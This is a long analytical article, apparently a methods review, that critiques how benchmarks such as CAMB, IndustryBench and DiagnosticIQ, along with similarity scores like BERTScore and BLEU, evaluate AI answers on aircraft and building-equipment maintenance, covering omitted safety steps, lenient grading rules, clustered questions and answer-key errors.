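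| 5 | | Check for leftover hardware and remove it |

The answer omits the MASTER switch, so a technician who follows it may work on the antenna with the aircraft's electrical system on. It also has the technician disconnect the connector at the beginning of the job instead of the end. In the reference, the connector comes free when the technician pulls the unscrewed antenna away, so it may be out of reach while the antenna is still in place. GPT-4.1's answer includes the claim that disconnecting it first is essential to isolate the antenna electrically, which sounds like a safety precaution and could reassure a reader who might otherwise have wondered about the power.

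The paper gives no similarity score for this answer and doesn't say whether the question was among the 100 that the team scored. The two texts share much of their vocabulary, including the antenna, screws, washers, fuselage and connector, so the score may well have been respectable. The missing switch also falls outside the test's safety category, because the question asks for a procedure and not for a caution. (That category had only 25 scored answers, too few to show that dangerous errors are rare.)

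### Changed numbers, negations and missing text

Other researchers have deliberately added errors to texts and measured how far the scores fall. None of the tests below used maintenance manuals, but the kinds of error are the same.

*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how BERTScore handles numbers by altering figures in financial sentences. BERTScore gave 0.97 to a pair of sentences that differed only in whether revenue had grown by 2% or 20%. It also rated growth of 4% as more similar to 40% than to 3.56%. The software treats 4 and 40 as one token each but splits 3.56 into three, so 4 has no single token to match. When one sentence was changed by different amounts, BERTScore ranked the smallest change as closer to the original than the largest in 83% to 92% of cases. Its accuracy fell to between 48% and 68% when the changes being compared were in different sentences, and guessing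 would give 50%. An average over 100 different questions involves this second kind of comparison.

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) measured how much an error in an English translation lowered its score, as a percentage of the drop that an essentially blank translation would cause. For BERTScore, a wrong number caused 4.4% of that drop, while putting the whole sentence in lower case caused 33%.

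Negation is a problem for the whole family of measures built on such language models. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, review several studies in which BERTScore and similar measures gave high scores to sentences with the opposite meaning. They also trained a negation-aware version of BLEURT, a measure that learns from human ratings. On Karpinska and colleagues' sentences, its sensitivity to negation was 0.93, against 0.15 for a standard version. Its sensitivity to wrong numbers was 0.09, against 0.05 for the standard version. The new version would therefore largely solve the problem of a missing "not" in "do not open the valve", but a wrong torque value would still barely affect the score.

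A missing step can even leave the score unchanged. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cut off the ends of news summaries and found that BERTScore's *F*₁ didn't fall as it should. Recall fell, but precision rose, because the remaining opening was the part most likely to agree with the reference. *F*₁ did fall when they cut single-sentence translations that were almost identical to their references. He, Zhang and colleagues advise reporting precision and recall along with *F*₁, or giving recall more weight. The Cessna team had to calculate both to get *F*₁, so they could have reported them with no extra work.

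In *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how well simpler measures for comparing lists of steps handle differences in order, using plans for stomach bypass surgery. One measure counts the changes needed to turn a plan into the standard sequence. It rejected 81% of the valid plans, because surgeons may do some steps in a different order. Another, which checks whether pairs of steps are in the same relative order, accepted 93% of the valid plans but caught only 11% of the plans with a dangerous or impossible order.

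### Ranking models by how closely they copy repair logs

*Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs*, a 2025 paper from Hitachi America by Kumar, Farahat and Gupta, ranks seven models by similarity scores. Each model was given a mechanic's description of a problem from the maintenance logs of a university flying programme and had to write the repair. Kumar, Farahat and Gupta compared each answer with the logged repair using ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and the cosine similarity of whole sentences.

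The evaluation used only the 2,859 problems with a single logged repair and excluded the 736 with 2 to 19. That avoids choosing a reference, but the excluded problems show that one description can have several reasonable repairs. A model that proposed a different but sensible repair for one of the remaining problems would lose points.

The top-scoring model depended on the measure, with Google's Gemma-3-4B getting the best ROUGE scores and GPT-4o leading on the other three. BERTScores differed by less than 0.02, from 0.853 for the weakest model to 0.871 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's BLEU score was only 0.05 out of a possible 1.

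One example in the paper shows how much of this comes from wording. The logged repair was "REMOVED & REPLACED ROCKER ARM & PUSH ROD", and all seven outputs shown recommend replacement. Their BLEU scores range from 0.05 to 0.54 and their BERTScores from 0.876 to 0.942, a spread more than three times the gap between the best and worst models. Before extra training on the logs, Gemma wrote "REPLACE" and "AND" and got a BLEU score of 0.10. Afterwards it wrote "REPLACED" and "&" in an otherwise identical sentence and got 0.54. The training raised Gemma's average BLEU score by up to 89%, and this example suggests at least part of the gain came from copying the mechanics' style.

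GPT-4o's 0.871 is almost the same as GPT-4.1's score in the Cessna test, although GPT-4o suggested repairs from one-line complaints without a manual, while GPT-4.1 was given the right manual page most of the time. The references and perhaps the software settings were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to compare BERTScores between studies.

### What similarity scores are good for

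Similarity scores remain popular because expert grading is expensive, which is also why the truck team automated its test. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) accept this reason in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, but they found that for most tasks, none of 25 measures agreed well with human graders on every criterion.

The scores are also repeatable. The same two texts get the same BERTScore whenever the settings are the same, and the software prints a code identifying the scoring model and version. When Kumar and colleagues ran their models three times, the average BERTScores had a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, even though the models' wording could vary between runs.

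Similarity scores work best for comparing versions of one system on the same questions. In Karpinska and colleagues' test, BERTScore rated the original translation above the damaged one 98% of the time, though the difference was often tiny. BLEU did so 79% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that BERTScore was better than earlier measures at picking the strongest of several systems. The Cessna team could reasonably use BERTScore to test whether GPT-4.1 does better with three pages than with five.

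Even then, the style of the answers has to stay the same. Telling GPT-4.1 not to repeat the question would probably raise the torque answer's score without making it more correct, and such a gain could hide the loss of a few cautions. It would be safer to use the scores to find the answers that changed most between versions and have someone read those.

### Checking for particular steps and tools

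Another approach is to write down what a safe answer must contain. For their surgical plans, Li and colleagues had two surgeons turn an existing protocol into rules about which steps are required and which must come before others. Under a similar rule for the antenna, that the MASTER switch must be off before anyone touches the connector, GPT-4.1's answer would fail however familiar its vocabulary. Writing such rules for every procedure in a 961-page manual would be a lot of work, but a team could start with the steps that protect people.

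Whether an omission counts as an error also depends on the scoring rule. *How2Everything* (2026) uses a model judge to look for "critical failures", which it defines as problems that prevent the goal or make the steps unusable. An answer that leaves out the switch might pass under that definition, because the antenna can be removed with the power on.

Ha and Islam (2026), two members of the Cessna team, dropped similarity scores in their next study, *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, which extended the system to suggest tools for work on a Lycoming aircraft engine. They used fastener sizes from the parts catalogue to build a table that links each task to the tools it needs. They then compared the system's suggestions with reference lists for eight questions. The suggestions matched the lists for six questions, including two that needed no tools and for which the system suggested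 none. In one of the two failures, on a question about crankcase maintenance, the system left out two special tools.

A missing tool is much easier to see in a list like this than in a BERTScore, but the comparison covers only the tools. The answer about removing a cylinder counted as a match although the search had not retrieved the whole procedure. The answer about inspecting the crankcase also counted as a match, although it told the technician to record measurements on a checklist for a different series of engine. Ha and Islam don't comment on the checklist, and the mistake may be in the manual.

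## Civil aviation maintenance questions and what counts as a correct answer

Anyone who grades answers against a list, as Ha and Islam did with tools, has to decide how much of the list an answer must cover and how to score an answer that also contains something harmful. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) made similar decisions for seven civil aviation maintenance tasks in *CAMB*. One model's scores ranged from 58% to 95% across the tasks, and the scoring rules probably explain part of that spread.

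### Seven tasks and their scoring rules

The team took its material from textbooks, troubleshooting manuals, exam papers, bilingual word lists and reports of past faults. The table shows results for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in July 2025 and which had the top score on four of the seven tasks.

| Task | Items | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of ten chapters a passage comes from | 613 | The right chapter | 94.94% |
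| Name the aircraft system at fault | 100 | The right system out of 27 | 74% |
| Translate English into Chinese | 1,336 | A BLEU score above 0.05 | 69.39% |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 7,969 | The right option | 68.87% |
| Say whether a fault matches a description | 5,984 | The right yes or no | 62.90% |
| Answer an open question | 202 | 0, 1 or 2 points from GPT-4o | 61.88% of points |
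| Suggest the next causes in a fault tree | 50 | Coverage of the reference list | 58% |

Nearly half of the 16,254 items are multiple-choice questions. Less than 2% are open questions or fault trees, the only tasks that require a model to write its own answer about maintenance. The highest score is on the task that looks easiest, matching a passage to its chapter, since the passage usually names the chapter's subject, such as fuel.

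Zhang and colleagues average scores across tasks for the search models they tested, but not for the language models. The best search model's average of 66.27 combines accuracy with three other kinds of score. It also seems to leave out the fault trees, on which that model scored 32. Including them lowers the average to 62.03.

### A translation threshold of 0.05

The team counted a translation as correct if its BLEU score, which measures shared runs of words, was above 0.05 out of 1. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* describes scores below 0.10 as "almost useless". For an example in English, suppose the reference is "Do not open the bleed valve while the pump is running" and a model writes "Open the bleed valve while the pump is running". Ignoring capitals, every run of words in the model's version also occurs in the reference, so the only penalty is for its shorter length.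 It scores 0.80, which is in the range Google Cloud labels "quality often better than human".

The same rule may fail perfect translations of short terms. Basic BLEU gives zero to any text that doesn't share a run of four words or characters with the reference. At least half the items in this set have a length of 3 or less, presumably in words or characters. One item is "keel beam", which is usually three characters in Chinese. Whether a correct translation of it can pass depends on how the scoring software treats short texts, which the paper doesn't cover.

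### Always answering "no match"

In the matching task, a model receives the name of a fault and a description from a troubleshooting manual, and answers 1 if they belong together or 0 if they don't. For each right pair, the team made three wrong ones by using search models to find the three most similar descriptions that belonged to other faults. If the language models were given the same 5,984 pairs, 4,488 of those were wrong, and a program that always answered 0 would score 75%.

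All 13 reported scores appear to be based on the same 5,984 pairs. With that many pairs, about four in ten percentages with two decimal places are impossible because no whole number of right answers produces them, but all 13 scores are possible.

Only five of the 13 beat 75%. DeepSeek-R1 did best with 86.92%, while three scores were below 50%, which is worse than tossing a coin. (The 13 include two models that the team ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.)

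Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model made. Rejecting a right pair sends the technician back to searching, but accepting a wrong one may send them to the procedure for another fault. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct got 2,220 pairs wrong. Since there were only 1,496 right pairs to reject, it must have accepted at least 724 wrong ones. Some of those may be errors in the answer key, because manuals contain nearly identical entries and the paper doesn't mention anyone checking the wrong pairs.

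*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar flaw in a test of AI agents, where returning nothing counted as success. The simplest remedy is to report what a trivial answer would score. Another is to use a measure that a trivial answer can't exploit, such as *F*₁, which is zero for a program that never finds a match. Zhang and colleagues already used *F*₁ to score the search models on this set.

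### Full marks for an answer with a harmful step

Of the 202 open questions, 105 come from exams, and the team wrote the other 97 from past faults. GPT-4o graded each answer against a reference. Its instructions were to give 2 points if the answer "essentially covers the core content" of the reference, 1 point if it contains part of it and 0 if it contains none. The instructions include no penalty for anything false or dangerous that the answer adds.

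Suppose the question is how to change the oil filter from the earlier example, and the reference is the manual's three steps. A model might answer:

> Shut off the pump and open the bleed valve until the gauge reads zero. Unscrew the filter bowl, fit a new filter and tighten the bowl to 25 N·m. Restart the pump and, once it is at full pressure, loosen the bowl half a turn to let out trapped air.

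The first two sentences cover everything in the reference, so the answer earns 2 points, even though following the third could spray the worker with pressurized oil. GPT-4o might give the answer a lower score, but only by departing from its instructions.

An examiner for UK aircraft maintenance licences would probably fail it. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014), which the UK has kept in amended form, requires a passing essay answer to contain 75% of the required key points and to have "no significant error related to any required key point". The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) lists safety precautions as possible key points in its guidance for these exams. The CAA also wants at least two technical staff to review each question and model answer independently.

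The 61.88% is the share of points earned, 250 out of a possible 404, but it is easy to misread as the share of questions answered correctly. The same score could come from 125 answers with full marks and 77 with none, or from 48 with full marks and 154 with one point each. The share of answers with full marks could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 62%.

*IndustryBench* (2026), a set of 2,049 questions in Chinese about industrial purchasing, has a separate safety check. A model judge first scores each answer from 0 to 3 for agreement with the reference. In a second pass, the judge also receives the standard or product record behind the question and flags the answer if it contradicts a safety requirement there. A flagged answer's score drops to zero. An expert checked 200 answers and considered 24 unsafe. The judge had flagged all 24 and three others.

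For Qwen3-235B-A22B, a close relative of the model in the table above, the judge flagged 17.6% of answers as unsafe. The size of the penalty implies that these answers had averaged about 1.8 points before their scores were cut to zero. The model averaged the same over all questions, so the correctness score did not distinguish the unsafe answers from the rest. The check also moved Kimi-K2.5 from third place to tenth and GPT-5.4, with only 2.8% of its answers flagged, from sixth to third.

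Added details seem to be a common source of these violations. *IndustryBench* also ran 13 models with extended reasoning, and 12 of them got lower final scores that way. The paper attributes this mainly to longer answers with unsupported details that contradicted the source. A check for contradictions would probably catch the loosened filter bowl but might miss an omitted bleed valve.

### Who graded the fault trees

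Each of the 50 fault trees starts from a real fault on a Boeing 737 or an Airbus A320 and branches into possible causes. A language model extracted the trees from case reports, and people then corrected them. The tested model receives the history so far and suggests up to five causes for the next level.

The paper describes the grading in two ways. In the main text, people award 0 points for no match, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a complete match. In the appendix, a prompt instructs GPT-4o to decide, yes or no, whether an answer "basically covers the core content" of the reference list. The appendix also includes charts comparing GPT-4o's judgments with human ones for two of the models.

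All 13 fault-tree scores are even percentages. Marking each of 50 trees yes or no always gives an even percentage, while marking them 0, 1 or 2 would probably make about half the scores odd. The published scores therefore look like they came from yes-or-no marks, although people could have given those too. If the marks were yes-or-no, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct passed 29 trees and the next-best model passed 25. With so few trees, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3's score of 58% runs from about 44% to 71%, so its lead could easily be due to chance.

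In the paper's example, an aircraft's weather radar shows storms in a clear sky, and the prompt asks for the next most probable causes. The next entry in the printed tree is mostly a record of later events. Mechanics refitted the transceiver and cleaned its connectors, a later flight found the scan angle 3 degrees too low, and then a failure code appeared. Nobody could predict all that from the history, so a sensible list of causes might fail, much as sensible causes did in the truck test. (The printed tree may be the draft that people later corrected.)

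### One model on eight aircraft

Most of the multiple-choice questions fall into 12 sets covering eight aircraft, four of which have separate sets for mechanical and electronic systems. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 82.45% on the A320 mechanical set and 54.39% on the set for the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. The published percentages are consistent with about 540 questions in each of these two sets, which is far too many for chance to explain the 28-point gap.

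The Hawker questions may be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the model knows less about that aircraft. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem.

| Question set | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A320, mechanical | 82.45% | 69.47% |
| Boeing 737NG, mechanical | 76.25% | 64.64% |
| Hawker 800XP | 54.39% | 57.76% |
| Premier | 57.17% | 63.06% |
| Gulfstream IV | 59.50% | 66.61% |
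| Overall | 68.87% | 63.81% |

The Qwen model is 5 points ahead overall, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is ahead on all three business jets. A company that maintains Gulfstreams would therefore pick the weaker model for its work if it chose by the overall score.

Results on one task are also a poor guide to results on another. Kimi-K2 was the best at naming the faulty system, with 84%, but scored 55.56% on matching. Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's matching score from 41.64% to 78.21% but lowered its multiple-choice score from 60.55% to 57.40%. According to the paper's text, reasoning helped the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B very slightly on multiple choice, but the paper's tables show a drop from 63.84% to 62.21%.

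### What an exam result establishes

Multiple-choice scores have real advantages. Software can mark the answers exactly, so the score doesn't depend on a lenient judge, and thousands of questions make it precise. One of CAMB's questions asks where a particular power control component sits in the aircraft. A model that often gets such questions wrong shouldn't write instructions from memory. Getting them right is only indirect evidence that it can write a procedure, as with the aerospace questions, and guessing among four options already gives 25%. (The next section looks at whether models keep choosing the right option when the wording or the options change.)

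Aviation regulators use the same kind of exam to license mechanics. The UK exam has three options per question and a pass mark of 75%. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct reached 75% on four of CAMB's 12 sets, but CAMB's questions are different from the exam's, so the comparison is loose.

Passing an exam is also only one of the requirements for a licence. *FAQ n.19094*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), distinguishes a written examination, which demonstrates theoretical knowledge, from a practical assessment, which measures competence. As adopted in 2014, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* also required one to five years of practical maintenance experience for most licences, depending on the category and the applicant's training. Most licence holders also needed a type rating to certify work on a complex aircraft. A mechanic's exam mark is therefore backed by evidence from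 practical work, but CAMB doesn't provide such evidence for a model.

There seems to be no later version of CAMB and no published CAMB score for newer models. The closest recent evidence is from Brooker and Hughes (2026), who wrote 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations and aviation rules for *Pre-Flight*. As of June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best score, 82.7%, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 64.0%. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in an informal quiz at a conference, but few took part. Brooker and Hughes argue that overall knowledge scores overstate operational competence. Their figures support this only modestly, since models failed 30.1% of the questions that need reasoning and 25.9% of those that need only recall.

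Here too, the average hides large differences between subjects. Models failed 22.7% of the questions on ground operations and 53.0% of those on US regulations. Some of the failures on US regulations were due to errors in the answer key. Brooker and Hughes reviewed the questions that models failed most often and found some where nearly every model had chosen the same "wrong" option, which fitted the regulation better than the keyed answer. They corrected the key for two questions, which all but one of the models then got right, and marked several more for expert review.

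Zhang and colleagues could run the same check with little extra work because they already have about a dozen models' answers to thousands of questions. Someone would still have to consult the sources, because models can also agree on a wrong answer. When asked where safety cones must go around an aircraft, the models in Brooker and Hughes' test tended to give a common practice that contradicts the manual.

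## Equipment faults tested with 6,690 questions drawn from 118 rules

A multiple-choice score like CAMB's usually comes from one wording of each question and one set of options. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) changed both in *DiagnosticIQ* and measured how far the scores fell. Their benchmark, released in May 2026 and later revised, has 6,690 questions about faults in building equipment such as air handlers, chillers and boilers. The team, mostly from IBM, generated all of them from 118 rules, so many of the questions are very similar and the test provides much less information than its size suggests.

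### From one rule to dozens of questions

Software in large buildings compares sensor readings with rules written by engineers. When the readings match a rule, it raises an alarm, and a technician has to work out the cause. Each rule in DiagnosticIQ has a set of conditions and a list of likely causes and checks, and often a minimum duration. Ten experts developed the rules over seven years for a working monitoring system.

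One rule covers a chiller that is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kW for three hours. The question lists four possible explanations: excessive cooling, an oil heater, clogged filters, or more equipment switched on than needed. The expected answer is the oil heater.

A program turns the rules into questions. It first lists every combination of conditions that would make a rule fire. In the paper's small example, a rule fires when (*c*₁ or *c*₂) and *c*₃ hold, which is the same as (*c*₁ and *c*₃) or (*c*₂ and *c*₃), so the rule gives two scenarios. An air-handler rule in the appendix contains two either-or choices, so it gives 2 × 2 = 4 scenarios.

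The program then combines each scenario with each of the rule's causes and different sets of wrong options. If the two-scenario rule had four causes and the program made three sets of options for each, it would produce 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 questions about one fault. These are "selection" questions, which ask for the most relevant cause, with wrong options drawn from rules about dissimilar faults. DiagnosticIQ has 5,180 of them, or about 44 per rule. The other 1,510 are "elimination" questions, which ask which option does not belong.

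### What 5,180 related questions are worth

If a model can recognize a fault, it will probably answer most of that rule's questions correctly, so after many questions on the same rule, another adds little information. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision.

To calculate it, statisticians use the intraclass correlation, ρ. This is 0 if answers to questions from the same rule are no more alike than answers to questions from different rules. It is 1 if a model always gets all of a rule's questions right or all of them wrong. De Silva and colleagues report an average of 0.896. They combine it with a standard formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, attributes to Kish:

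1. The number of questions per rule is *m* = 5,180 / 118, or about 44.
2. The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 43 × 0.896, or about 40.
3. The effective sample size is 5,180 / 40, or about 130.

Confidence intervals widen with the square root of the design effect, so they should be about 6.3 times as wide as for 5,180 unrelated questions. But when De Silva and colleagues calculated the intervals directly from each model's scores on the rules, the intervals were only 3.2 times as wide, at ±4.14 points on average instead of ±1.28.

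The reported correlation (ρ = 0.896) is probably too high. For a model that is right 75% of the time, it would give the rule scores a standard deviation of √(0.896 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 0.41. The model would then have to answer all or none of the questions correctly for nearly every rule. The standard deviation in the paper is 0.222, and only 7.3% of the rule scores are exactly 0% or 100%. Those figures fit a ρ of about 0.2, a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500. They also agree with the intervals being 3.2 times as wide. The 0.896 may instead be the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, which would be about 0.9 when ρ is 0.2.

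An effective sample of 500 is still less than a tenth of the number of questions. The correction varies a lot between tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that it tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on another with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages. Jo's test of the aircraft manual search has the same structure, with about six queries per task, so its precision also depends on how alike those queries are.

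De Silva and colleagues tested whether the two best models, apparently Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, differ. The *p*-value is 0.15 if every question is treated as independent, but 0.51 if each rule is treated as one observation to account for clustering. A *p*-value of 0.51 means that if the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time.

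Neither test separates Gemini from Opus 4.6, but testing by question instead of by rule would probably have changed the finding for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On selection questions, GPT-5.4 was 2.14 points behind Opus 4.6, while Gemini was 0.81 behind. If the two comparisons are about equally noisy, a question-level test would have made the larger gap statistically significant, with *p* well below 0.01. When tested by rule, no pair among the four leading models differs significantly. An appendix still calls Opus 4.6's lead in Elo ratings, a ranking method from chess, statistically distinguishable, but De Silva and colleagues note in the main text that the intervals for those ratings come from resampling questions, not rules.

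This kind of rule-level analysis is reasonable with 118 rules. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual corrections, so the 16 types of equipment would be too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that standard intervals can fail on small sets of clustered questions. For comparing many models at once, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends a single statistical model in which every group of questions has its own difficulty. That would suit DiagnosticIQ, where 29 language models answered the same questions.

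### Averages by question and by equipment

Air handlers account for 58% of the questions, so an average over all questions mostly reflects how well a model diagnoses air handlers. To balance this, De Silva and colleagues also calculate a model's accuracy on each of the 16 types of equipment and average the results. The headline score of 73.6% for Opus 4.6 was calculated this way.

Averaging by equipment also has a drawback, because types with few rules count as much as types with many. Fans, lighting, backup power supplies and plate heat exchangers have only one rule each but together make up a quarter of the score, while the 55 air-handler rules make up a sixteenth. De Silva and colleagues recommend first averaging the questions within each rule, then the rules within each type, and then the types. This stops rules with many scenarios from dominating their type, but the four single rules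 still make up a quarter of the total.

| Model (selection questions only) | By question | By equipment type | By rule | By rule, then equipment type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.43% | 73.54% | 75.85% | 75.26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76.62% | 70.84% | 74.99% | 71.99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.29% | 72.07% | 73.84% | 73.47% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 73.80% | 70.55% | 72.50% | 71.60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.07% | 68.31% | 70.15% | 69.55% |

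Opus 4.6 leads on all four averages, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 swap second place.

Among the lower-ranked models, the choice of average can change the conclusion. As a baseline, De Silva and colleagues used small encoders that pick the option closest in meaning to the question, much as the search in the truck test picked fault codes. They write that half of the language models cannot beat this method when there are ten options. Their table shows the best encoder ahead of 16 of the 29 models when scores are averaged by equipment type, but it is ahead of only five when they are averaged by question.

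### Why the most accurate model didn't save the most money

Each rule comes with an estimate of how much money the right action saves in energy and downtime. De Silva and colleagues added up these estimates for each model's correct answers. Gemini had the highest total, at $3.13 million to $4.82 million, followed by Opus 4.6 at $3.04 million to $4.74 million. Opus 4.6 had more correct answers, but Gemini did better on the rules with large savings.

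The lead is about 3% at the low end and 2% at the high end. A few expensive rules could account for it, so it may well be due to chance. The total is also hard to interpret as money, because the paper describes it in one place as a sum over questions and in another as a sum over rules. A sum over questions would count the same saving dozens of times.

Every wrong answer scores zero, so one that sends a technician to replace a working part scores the same as a harmless one. Weighting answers by their consequences is still sensible, and a safety team could weight them by injuries. The ranking might then change again, but the rules include no estimates of harm to use as weights.

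### More options and new wording

A harder version of the test gives each question ten options instead of four. The leading model, Opus 4.6, fell from 73.6% to 59.8%, and only five of the 29 models stayed above 50%. Most of Opus 4.6's loss was on selection questions, where its score fell from 77.4% to 54.4%. Its score on elimination questions fell from 78.9% to 73.4%.

The extra options on selection questions come from rules about similar faults, while the original wrong options come from rules about dissimilar ones. The drop therefore reflects both more options and more plausible ones. The extra options also make a second defensible answer more likely, because two similar faults can share a cause that the experts listed under only one.

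Lack of knowledge can't explain some of the low scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 3.4% of the ten-option selection questions right, while random guessing would get 10%. It may have chosen the plausible new options over the expected answers, or the scoring may have rejected the format of its replies. The paper's sample prompt asks for the "option(s)", which suggests that more than one answer could be correct when only one is. Two of the options in that prompt are also nearly the same.

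De Silva and colleagues then altered the ten-option questions by shuffling the conditions and options, changing labels such as A, B and C to P, Q and R, and replacing the sentence that asks the question. Opus 4.6's overall accuracy barely changed, at 59.9% on the altered questions, but it answered only 48.0% of the questions correctly in both versions. It answered about 11% correctly only in the original form and about 12% only in the new one, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average.

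The 48% should be compared with the ten-option score, not the 73.6% on four options. Part of the inconsistency may also be ordinary variation between runs, which the team could measure by asking the same unchanged question twice. Two of the other results can't be right as described, because a model can't answer both versions correctly more often than it answers one of them correctly. Mistral Medium scored 21.1% on the reworded questions but is reported to have got 34.0% right in both versions, and Mistral Small's figures have the same problem.

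In DiagnosticIQ, rewriting the symbolic conditions as ordinary sentences lowered the scores of 17 models by an average of 4.2 points; Opus 4.6 lost 2.0 points. *FailureSensorIQ*, an earlier IBM benchmark about which sensors reveal which failures, also found that performance dropped when the questions were altered or contained distractions.

### Reversing the readings

In the most revealing test, De Silva and colleagues changed the sensor readings by reversing the greater-than and less-than signs in the conditions, and added the option "None of the above". For the chiller rule, the condition would change from a machine that is off but drawing more than 5 kW to one that is off and drawing less than 5 kW. The rule no longer applies, so they count "None of the above" as the only valid answer.

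Opus 4.6 chose "None of the above" 20.7% of the time and gave the old answer 63.4% of the time. None of the eight models tested chose it on more than 24.0% of the questions. A technician who relied on such a model might look for a fault in a machine that is working normally.

De Silva and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more confidently wrong here, because Opus 4.6 kept the old answer more often than the two Mistral models they first compared it with. But Opus 4.6 also gave that answer more often to begin with.

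| Model | Expected answer, original conditions | Same answer, reversed conditions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 63.4% | 0.82 |
| Mistral Medium | 61.4% | 50.2% | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small | 60.2% | 48.8% | 0.81 |

If all three models answered the full set of questions both times, reversing the conditions made each lose about the same share of these answers. In that case, the test provides no evidence that the stronger model relies less on the readings.

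The old answer may also be less wrong than the scoring implies. An oil heater could draw less than 5 kW, so it could still explain why a chiller uses a little power while off. A faulty sensor can read too low as well as too high. The questions also ask for the most likely cause, which suggests that there is a fault. If the reversed set includes elimination questions, their old answers are still true, because an unrelated cause stays unrelated when the readings change.

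The team checked the reversed questions by hand, so these objections probably don't explain most of the 63%. The result fits a model that connects a group of sensors with a typical fault and gives too little weight to their values. Having specialists answer the same reversed questions would show how often "None of the above" is the best choice.

### Twelve questions that every practitioner got wrong

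To compare the models with people, De Silva and colleagues gave 40 selection questions to nine engineering practitioners, who could not look anything up. The practitioners averaged 45.0%, with individual scores from 25.0% to 67.5%. The four who reported experience with chillers or air handlers averaged 41.9%. The 29 models averaged 56.0% on the same questions, and the best scored 80.0%. With only 40 questions, no model was significantly better than the best practitioner.

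There were 12 questions that none of the nine got right. The top frontier model answered 10 of them, and the rule authors had classed all 12 as entry-level.

The models' average lead depends on those 12 questions. Across all 29 models, 61% of the answers to them were correct, while the practitioners scored zero. On the other 28 questions, the practitioners averaged 64% and the models about 54%. The best model is still ahead on those 28, since it got 32 questions right overall and so must have scored at least 71% on them. Whether a typical model knows more than a typical practitioner therefore depends on why the practitioners scored zero on the 12.

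Something must have led the practitioners to prefer incorrect options, because bad luck does not explain the result well. If nine people guess among four options, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75⁹, or 7.5%. Even if the practitioners had guessed on every question, only about three of the 40 would have received no correct responses.

The nine practitioners may have lacked specialist knowledge that the models had. Operating a chiller is different from writing rules to detect its faults, and none of the nine held the fault-detection credentials the rule authors had. The rule authors also worked from the published guidelines of ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, and similar material could be in the models' training text. De Silva and colleagues favour this explanation, though they claim only that leading models outperform practitioners like these, not certified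 specialists.

The options could also have given the models clues. On the 12 questions, models tended to do well when the expected answer shared vocabulary with the conditions. For example, one answer mentions pump problems, and its conditions refer to coolant pressure. To test this more widely, the team found words that appeared in the conditions and in exactly one option, and replaced them with a placeholder. About 60% of the questions had such a word. The four leading models lost only 2.1 points on average, so shared words can't explain most of their success.

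Other clues would remain after that change. One question, about a pump whose pressure is more than 4 psi from its target, has four options: an overwritten lighting schedule, wrongly sized equipment, a unit that blows off too much air, and pressure sensors that need calibration or repair. Anyone can rule out the lighting schedule without knowing how to diagnose a pump. The practitioners could rule it out too, so such clues explain high scores in general better than they explain the 12 questions. This could be tested directly by hiding the conditions and counting how often models still choose the expected option.

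The training results are also consistent with such clues. When the team trained a small Qwen model on the air-handler questions with written explanations, its score on all other equipment rose from 66.9% to 80.3%. The model may have learned a general way to diagnose faults, or just how the program builds its questions.

The answer key could be at fault too. The pump question's printed answer is the pressure sensors. An expert who reviewed a model's explanation of it wrote that the rule looks for a motor drive that should be changing speed but isn't, perhaps because someone left it in manual mode. None of the four options says that. On the chiller question, a reviewer thought "excess equipment is on" could also be right. (The next section looks at how engineers graded explanations like these.)

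Some of the expected answers to the 12 questions are as vague as "Larger AHU problem" (AHU stands for air handling unit). A practitioner who chose a specific cause would score zero. De Silva and colleagues could look for flaws like this in the answer key much as Brooker and Hughes did in their airport test, starting with the options the practitioners chose. If all nine practitioners chose the same option, an independent specialist should check the key before anyone counts the question as one where the models did better.

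### Newer models with lower scores

The 29 models include several generations from the same companies, and the newer ones are not always better.

| Model | By equipment type | By question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.1% | 65.4% |
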